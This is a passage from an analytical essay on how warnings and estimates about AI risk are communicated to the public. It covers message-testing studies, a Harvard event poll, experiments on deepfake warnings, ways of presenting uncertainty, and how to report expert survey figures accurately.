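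Warnings about jobs came first, warnings about children did almost as well, and warnings about existential risk came last. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons: people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and remember information better when it relates to their own lives. Parents can imagine a child becoming attached to a chatbot more easily than a machine taking over the world, which nobody has experienced.

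These explanations are plausible, but the test didn't examine them. It also measured only how the messages compared with each other. For example, the jobs message would rank above the extinction message whether they persuaded 60% and 55% of readers to sign a petition, or 6% and 1%. A campaigner would want to know the actual percentages, but to measure those the researchers would have had to offer people a real petition.

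Three messages are also limited evidence for judging a theme. The mental health theme scored poorly largely because of one line about AI as a therapist, and its average was neutral without that line. A better-written sentence about extinction might similarly have raised the average for existential risk. The abstract describes existential risk as the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

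Two of the paper's four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public over AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State. They say they were themselves moved by early warnings of mortal danger. Their ranking is more believable because they had no obvious reason to want such warnings to fail, although they did have a reason to want some other message to work.

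They advise campaigning on jobs and children to get policies that reduce AI's risks in general. They explain that vivid stories can make people overestimate how common an event is, and recommend stories of real harm "regardless of how common they may be". Anyone who follows this advice chooses claims for their effect, but a true account of one child's death becomes a weaponised claim only if the campaigner lets people believe that such deaths are frequent.

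People who hear an hour of argument may react differently from people who compare one-line messages. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a talk at Harvard University on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book and is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13 minutes. Harvard's Division of Science, its library and the Harvard Book Store hosted the event.

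Kestin and Soares polled the audience before and after, and 89 people answered both times. The average estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports. Of the 89, 29 people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 didn't change. The effect depended on how much people had already heard about the subject:

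| Earlier familiarity | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The pattern is believable because someone who has heard an argument many times has little reason to react to it again. This fits the forecasters who argued for months in 2022 and barely changed their views. The experts' row reflects only two people changing their minds, so it is weak evidence.

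But there was no comparison group, and the man whose argument was being tested helped write the questions and the report. People who have just listened to a speaker may also feel they should agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. The second poll came straight after the talk, and the effect may have faded later, as it did in the chatbot experiments on political persuasion. Before the event, 93% of those polled already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority, compared with 70% of US voters who were polled on the same sentence in 2023.

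### Do warnings about fakes make people distrust the truth?

One fear is that warning people about deepfakes will make them distrust real videos. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and Peter Aronow tested this in two online experiments, published in 2022 as *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*. They warned some participants that deepfakes exist, then showed them political videos. The warning didn't help people tell fake videos from real ones. It made them more likely to think the videos they watched were fake, even when they were real.

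A larger study found much the same with false stories in general, rather than deepfakes. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (2024), Emma Hoes and four colleagues tested fact-checks, tips on spotting false news, and news coverage about misinformation on 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three made people less likely to believe false statements, but also less likely to believe true ones.

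Whether this is harmful depends on how many true and false stories people see. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning stops a person from believing 10% of the false stories they see and 5% of the true ones. If they see 50 of each, they avoid five false beliefs and lose 2.5 true ones, which may be a net benefit. If they see 990 true stories and ten false ones, they avoid one false belief and lose about 50 true ones. The second case is probably much closer to what most people see, since AI fakes were rare in recent elections even among false stories.

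Warnings can also affect how people feel about democracy. In an experiment reported in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse* (2024), Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch showed Americans alarming messages about disinformation. The messages made people see disinformation as a greater danger, lowered their satisfaction with the state of democracy and raised their support for strict limits on online speech. So a politician who calls deepfakes an atomic bomb may make voters a little less satisfied with democracy, even if they never see a deepfake. This was a single experiment in one country, and it measured attitudes just after people had read the messages. The effect might fade within a day, or it might build up if people read such warnings every week.

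In *The Liar's Dividend: Can Politicians Claim Misinformation to Evade Accountability?*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno describe five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They tested for the liar's dividend, the advantage of dismissing genuine evidence as fake. They showed participants reports of real scandals involving politicians. Some participants then read an invented response in which the politician falsely called the story fake.

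When a scandal was reported in writing, politicians who falsely called it fake kept more support than those who apologised or said nothing, among both supporters and opponents. The same lie achieved little when the scandal was on video. It also did not lower people's trust in the media generally, which counts against the idea that each such lie damages trust more widely.

The finding about video matters most for AI, but it is also the most likely to be out of date. People believed the videos in those experiments partly because convincing fakes were still hard to make, and in 2026 anyone can make one. If viewers now doubt video as readily as text, the liar's dividend should apply to both. Confirming that would require repeating the video experiments with today's audience.

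Warnings about deepfakes help create an audience that thinks fakes are common, which is all the advantage requires, even without an actual fake. But without warnings, voters would be unprepared for real fakes such as the robocall in New Hampshire. Warnings that include how rare such fakes have been might avoid some of the damage, though this is a guess based on the experiments, which didn't test it.

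### Too many claims, and claims that conflict

Many people already feel that there is too much news. The Reuters Institute at the University of Oxford surveys news audiences in dozens of countries each year. In its 2025 *Digital News Report*, 40% of people said they sometimes or often avoided the news, up from 29% in 2017. In 2024, 39% said the amount of news wore them out, up from 28% in 2019. These figures concern wars and elections at least as much as AI, and they don't measure whether anyone has stopped listening to AI warnings.

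The closest research on conflicting expert advice comes from health. Rebekah Nagler, a health communication researcher at the University of Minnesota, studied conflicting news reports about whether foods such as wine, fish and coffee are good for people. In *Adverse Outcomes Associated with Media Exposure to Contradictory Nutrition Messages* (2014), she found that people who had seen more of these reports were more confused about nutrition and more inclined to think that scientists keep changing their minds. The confusion also seemed to lead to doubts about advice that hardly anyone disputes, such as eating vegetables and exercising.

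That study was a survey, and people who are already confused may notice contradictions more. Nagler and other colleagues later ran an experiment that randomly assigned some people to see conflicting health stories. Those people were then less receptive to messages about other, undisputed health advice, so the conflict seems to be at least part of the cause.

If the same happens with AI, the dispute over extinction might lead people to dismiss warnings about its other risks. Someone who has heard both that AI will kill everyone and that this is a hoax might ignore a sound, undisputed warning about voice-cloning fraud. But the parallel may not hold. People choose what to eat every day and need advice they can use, whereas most can do very little about superintelligence. The AI dispute also has recognisable political sides, so people may avoid the confusion by listening only to their own side.

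None of the experiments on AI described here was designed to test this. Hoes and Gilardi showed each participant only one kind of headline, and Trippenbach and colleagues asked people to compare warnings with other warnings. A direct test wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could show one group an extinction warning, another a dismissal, a third both and a fourth neither, then ask all of them how sure they were of their views and whether they would heed an unrelated warning about fraud.

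The limited evidence about AI doesn't suggest that the public is growing more confused. "Not sure" answers have become less common in most age groups, even though the dispute has become much louder. At the Harvard event, where people heard objections as well as the argument, average confidence rose from 2.7 to 3.0 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among those who had known only a little about the subject. But the audience listened for an hour to one author and a polite moderator, which is a much calmer way to hear two sides than most people get.

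## How can a disputed estimate be communicated fairly?

Anyone who reports an estimate of AI risk has to decide how much of the uncertainty to include. Suppose three panels of ten experts each estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe this century. On the first panel, everyone answers "somewhere between 1% and 20%". On the second, five people say 1% and five say 20%. On the third, all ten say 10% but admit they are more or less guessing. A newspaper could report that each panel put the risk at about 10%, but its readers would miss the first panel's range, the second panel's disagreement and the weakness of the third panel's evidence.

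Researchers have tested how audiences react to each kind of doubt, but mostly with stories about health, the climate and official statistics.

### Ranges, weak evidence and disagreement

Many scientists and officials fear that the public will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and three colleagues tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, published in 2020 as *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, presented either alone, with a numerical range, or with a statement that the true figure could be higher or lower. One experiment took place on the BBC News website. People noticed the uncertainty but trusted the number and its source only slightly less, mainly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

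A range may tell people how wrong a number could be, whereas a vague warning leaves them to guess. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of AI killing everyone at more than 10% within a decade. That same month, Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano now saw "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Hubinger's figure is specific enough to argue with, but readers can't tell whether Christiano means 2% or 40%, or one year or five. The headline also refers to "human extinction", though Christiano's quotation is about losing control.

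Telling readers that evidence is weak lowers their trust more than giving them a range does. In two experiments published in 2021, Claudia Schneider and colleagues showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevents COVID-19. People who read that the quality of the evidence was low trusted the information less and thought eye protection less effective. People who read that the quality was high reacted much like those who had read nothing about quality. Readers seem to assume that evidence is good unless told otherwise. If that also holds for AI, readers who see "5%" printed in a newspaper without comment will assume that good evidence supports it.

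Audiences seem to react worse to disagreement between experts than to imprecise estimates. The psychologist Michael Smithson found in 1999 that people would rather hear two experts give the same vague answer than two different precise ones, even when the information is the same. They would probably trust the panel that agreed on "between 1% and 20%" more than the panel that split. In a 2014 experiment by Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen, even modest dissent among scientists reduced Americans' support for environmental policy. A 2020 review by Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice, covering dozens of experiments, found that numerical ranges had neutral or positive effects on audiences, while disagreement often had negative ones.

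None of these experiments used a forecast of AI catastrophe, so their results may not apply to one. Van der Bles and her colleagues put fairly narrow ranges around facts that someone could in principle measure. Shendruk (2026) reports in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that in the 2022 forecasting tournament, estimates of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 ran from 0% to about 75% within nearly every group. Readers might conclude from such a wide range that nobody knows anything.

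They would not be far wrong, and a fair report should let them see it. Public trust is a poor measure of good communication, because someone might keep it undeservedly by hiding a disagreement.

### The climate panel's fixed words

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, has the best-known system for reporting uncertainty. Its authors use fixed words for fixed ranges of probability. The table shows which word would apply to some of the AI estimates in circulation, although these concern different outcomes and dates:

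| IPCC wording | Probability | An AI estimate in that range |
|---|---|---|
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Superforecasters in 2022: 0.38% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Median in the 2023 Expert Survey: 5% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Concerned group in the adversarial collaboration: 20% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Average at the Harvard event, before the talk: 50.5% |
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Roman Yampolskiy: 99% |

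Fixed definitions let hundreds of authors mean the same thing by "likely", but readers may not share that meaning. When David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from the panel's reports to people in 24 countries, the readers interpreted the words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, taking "very likely" to mean much less than 90% and "very unlikely" much more than 10%. Printing the numbers beside the words helped. Adam Harris and Adam Corner found in 2011 that people also take the same word to mean a higher probability when the outcome is worse. A 5% chance of extinction is "very unlikely" on the panel's scale, but some readers would find that phrase reassuring and others would take it to mean 20% or more.

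The panel also rates its confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how far experts agree. This separates how probable something is from how well anyone knows the probability, which a p(doom) does not do. But the same rating covers both weak evidence and disagreement, so "low confidence" could describe either the panel that split or the panel that was guessing, unless the authors explain which.

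The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change generally gives a likelihood only when its confidence is high, so it would probably refuse to put one on an AI catastrophe. It faced a similar problem with the collapse of ice sheets. In 2021 it projected that, with very high emissions, the sea would *likely* rise by 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It added, with low confidence, that a rise approaching two metres "cannot be ruled out". This told policymakers about the danger and how little anyone knew about its probability. The disadvantage is that "cannot be ruled out" could describe a 0.1% risk or a 40% risk, and a government might respond to those very differently.

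### Each group's number, side by side

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an evidence review for governments led by Yoshua Bengio, presents disagreement differently. In discussing whether AI could soon speed up its own development enough to fit six years of progress into two, it first says that experts disagree. It then gives the median estimate for each group in a pilot study, 20% for AI forecasting experts and 8% for superforecasters, and describes the current evidence as mixed.

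The passage shows readers who disagrees and by how much, which an average of 14% would have hidden. It also gives a reason opinions might change. Estimates rose to 18% for a future in which AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects, and other people will be able to check whether that happens. However, the passage is imprecise in attributing this rise to "forecasters" in general. The AI experts were already at 20%, so the word must refer to the superforecasters or to everyone together.

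Two medians side by side can also make the groups look more clearly divided than they were. Some superforecasters may have answered 30% and some AI experts 1%, but readers couldn't tell that from the medians. Such figures also go out of date quickly. Nine months after the report came out, METR estimated that one company's models were already improving about twice as fast as before. That is less than the threefold speed-up in the pilot study and is measured from a different baseline, but forecasters who had seen the estimate might not have answered 8%.

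Reports can also separate what experts dispute from what they agree on. The Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, published in July 2026, does this for a survey about the world in 2035. The experts disagreed about almost everything, but nearly all thought that governments were failing to keep up with AI and that AI companies were gaining power relative to the public sector. Separating the two could keep a dispute over one question from making people doubt everything else, as conflicting stories about wine and coffee seem to make people doubt advice about vegetables. But the title doesn't mention that these were experts in foreign policy, so their agreement is useful evidence about governments but little evidence of how AI will develop.

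### One sentence that everyone can sign

The Center for AI Safety's 22-word *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* contains no numerical estimate of the risk. The organisers explained that people can find it difficult to voice concerns about the most severe risks, and that they had kept the statement short to overcome this. It worked, in that hundreds of people who would never have agreed on a probability or a policy signed it, and their signatures showed that cranks were not the only people worried about extinction.

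A list of signatures, however, can't show what share of AI experts agree with the statement, because nobody knows how many read it and decided not to sign. Climate communicators have such a figure, since researchers have repeatedly measured how many climate scientists think humans are warming the planet. In 2024 Bojana Večkalov, Sandra Geiger and colleagues reported the results of testing the "97% of climate scientists agree" message in 27 countries. The message corrected people's ideas of what scientists think and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but it didn't increase their support for public action.

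No such share exists for extinction from AI. The Expert Survey comes closest to consensus on a milder claim, that research on AI safety should get higher priority, which about 70% of respondents supported in 2023. Pillay (2024), writing in *Time*, reported that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritise it, which presented a large majority as unanimous and left out the other 30%.

### Should anyone publish the probabilities?

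Some researchers would rather not ask experts for probabilities of catastrophe. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that such surveys "mask the uncertainty and diversity" that are normal in science. A researcher who types 5% into a box can't explain that the answer depends on what governments do, or that some other danger seems more pressing. The number also doesn't show how sure the researcher is, since someone who has studied the problem for years and someone who has just made up a figure can both type 5%.

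This is a good argument for asking more questions, such as the lowest and highest figures a respondent would find plausible. It's a weaker argument against publishing the answers, because most of the diversity is lost later, when somebody summarises them. Grace's team collected thousands of separate numbers, but a median makes them look like one opinion. Similarly, the University College London team's data has 51 categories of worry, but the abstract gives a figure only for existential risk.

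In her FAQ for AI Impacts, Katja Grace argues that rough numbers are worth publishing because they disprove the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried, and because governments have to guess anyway.

Her first reason is stronger because it depends only on what researchers believe. If half of those who answered gave at least 5%, then many AI researchers take the danger seriously, and that is true even if all their forecasts are worthless. Her second reason depends on the forecasts being informative about the danger itself, and there is little evidence that they are.

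Shendruk calls such a probability "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that famous people's numbers get their authority from reputation instead of data, and that combining many baseless numbers only produces another one. This is a strong objection to writing "there is a 5% chance that AI will kill us all", but not to writing "half of the researchers gave 5% or more", which reports a measurement of opinion. She goes too far when she writes that experts' guesses are no better than anyone else's. As evidence she quotes Grace and colleagues' admission that AI experts are not accurate forecasters across the range of questions, but that isn't a comparison with the public. Experts did better than the public on the speed of AI progress, where someone has compared them.

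Her own table of famous people's p(doom)s shows the format at its worst. It lists Amodei at 10–25%, Musk at 10–30% and Altman at "more than 0%". The figures are almost useless to a reader because the table gives no dates and doesn't show whether they all had the same outcome in mind.

Scientific American also objects to the survey's framing, arguing that asking about extinction promotes the idea. Grace replies that half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks, such as misinformation and inequality, before any mention of extinction. This addresses the survey's effect on respondents, but not on people who read about the results. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, reading five headlines about extinction made participants rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, so news stories about the survey may well do the same. Coverage of almost any poll about a danger could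 have a similar effect, and that is hardly a reason to keep the results secret.

An obvious compromise is to publish the estimate together with its weaknesses. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes the strengths and limitations of each forecasting method. It explains that surveys capture the beliefs of people with direct knowledge of technical progress, but are prone to framing effects and may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential.

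A report can also give the arguments instead of the number. The mathematician Timothy Gowers does this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), where he describes the dispute as a series of layers. The bottom layer contains the arguments people think of first, the next contains the standard replies, and the one above contains the replies to those. His own main argument used to be that an AI would have to *want* to kill everyone, and that it wasn't clear an AI could want anything. He now places his old arguments in the bottom layer. He asks only that people who dismiss the danger for such reasons find out what the replies are, and he isn't trying to convert anyone.

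Readers can judge the reasoning in an account like this, which they can't do with a percentage. But it takes far longer to read and doesn't show how large the danger is. A biased writer can also make either side seem to win by choosing which layer to stop at.

Gowers still finds a number useful. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. He must mean a tenth of a percentage point, because cutting a 5% risk by 0.1% of itself would save only about 400,000. People want numbers like this because they make it possible to compare a vague hope with other uses of a mathematician's time. But nobody knows whether mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, and readers could mistake the eight million for a finding.

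### A news paragraph with everything in it

Scott Alexander's summary of the latest Expert Survey, the 2024 wave, doesn't say which version of the extinction question produced its main figure. A careful reporter would find that out before making the new figure the main story. Until then, a fair paragraph could lead with the 2023 result and add the newer one with a warning:

> In a 2023 survey, AI researchers typically put the chance that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" at 5%. The question set no deadline. At least half of the answers were 5% or lower, but more than four in ten were 10% or higher. Another group was asked about humans failing to control AI and typically said 10%. About 15% of the 20,000 researchers invited took part, and 1,321 of them answered the main question. Their answers are personal judgements, since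 nobody has a reliable way to calculate this risk. The answers also predate today's AI systems. In a 2024 survey by the same team, published in September 2026, over half of 1,580 researchers said at least 10%, but the two surveys may have asked different questions.

Each part is there because leaving it out has caused a mistake, or easily could:

| Part of the paragraph | What can go wrong without it |
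|---|---|
| The exact outcome | Readers picture everyone dying and forget disempowerment |
| No deadline | Readers supply a date of their own |
| The year of the survey | Readers think the researchers had seen the AI of 2026 |
| "Typically", for the median | Someone calls 5% the mean, as IFLScience did, when the mean was 16.2% |
| The spread | One number looks like a consensus |
| The other version of the question | Someone attaches the 5% to losing control of AI, as Gizmodo did |
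| The response rate and number of answers | Readers can't judge who might be missing, or think that all 2,778 participants answered |
| "Personal judgements" | A guess looks like a measurement |

Deadlines are particularly easy to get wrong. Shendruk quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, but a few lines later she gives the risk as more than 10% "by 2030". If a 10% risk were spread evenly over the ten years from September 2026, the risk up to the end of 2030 would be only about 4.4%. Shendruk was trying to calm people down, but her shorter deadline more than doubles that figure.

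### What has to stay

That paragraph has about 130 words, and few editors would print all of it. Many readers already feel worn out by the news and may stop reading if every figure comes with eight qualifications, so it helps to know which parts to cut first.

An estimate reported without the outcome, the deadline or the people who answered becomes a different claim, and probably a false one. Who answered matters a great deal. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the Harvard audience's median was between 40% and 60% on nearly the same question. Those people were at a talk about extinction, so "people put the risk of AI catastrophe at about 50%" would be a very misleading summary of the poll. The year of the estimate also has to be included, because AI changes so fast.

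The word "guess", or something like it, also has to stay, because if Schneider's finding applies to AI, readers will assume the evidence is good when nobody mentions its quality. The spread needs at least a brief mention, since experts who disagree this much shouldn't appear to agree.

The response rate, the number of answers and the other version of the question can go further down the article or behind a link. They affect how far to trust the estimate but don't change what it means, and people often misread a response rate when they see it on its own. Mathias Sundin, for example, miscalculated a 17% response rate as 4% by dividing by the wrong group. A caveat about the sample can be brief. Pew Research Center (2025) explained in a couple of sentences that it left the experts' answers unweighted because nobody has reliable figures for the whole population of AI experts, and that the results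 represent only the experts who responded.

A single sentence has room for everything that has to stay:

> AI researchers who answered a 2023 survey typically guessed a 5% chance that AI would one day cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, though their answers varied widely.

It is four times as long as "AI researchers see 5% chance of human extinction", but takes only a few seconds more to read. The long version must still be available to anyone who wants to check the short one. Grace thinks misunderstandings of her survey spread partly because her team's write-up of the 2022 wave was too terse, so even journalists who looked up the source may not have found what they needed.
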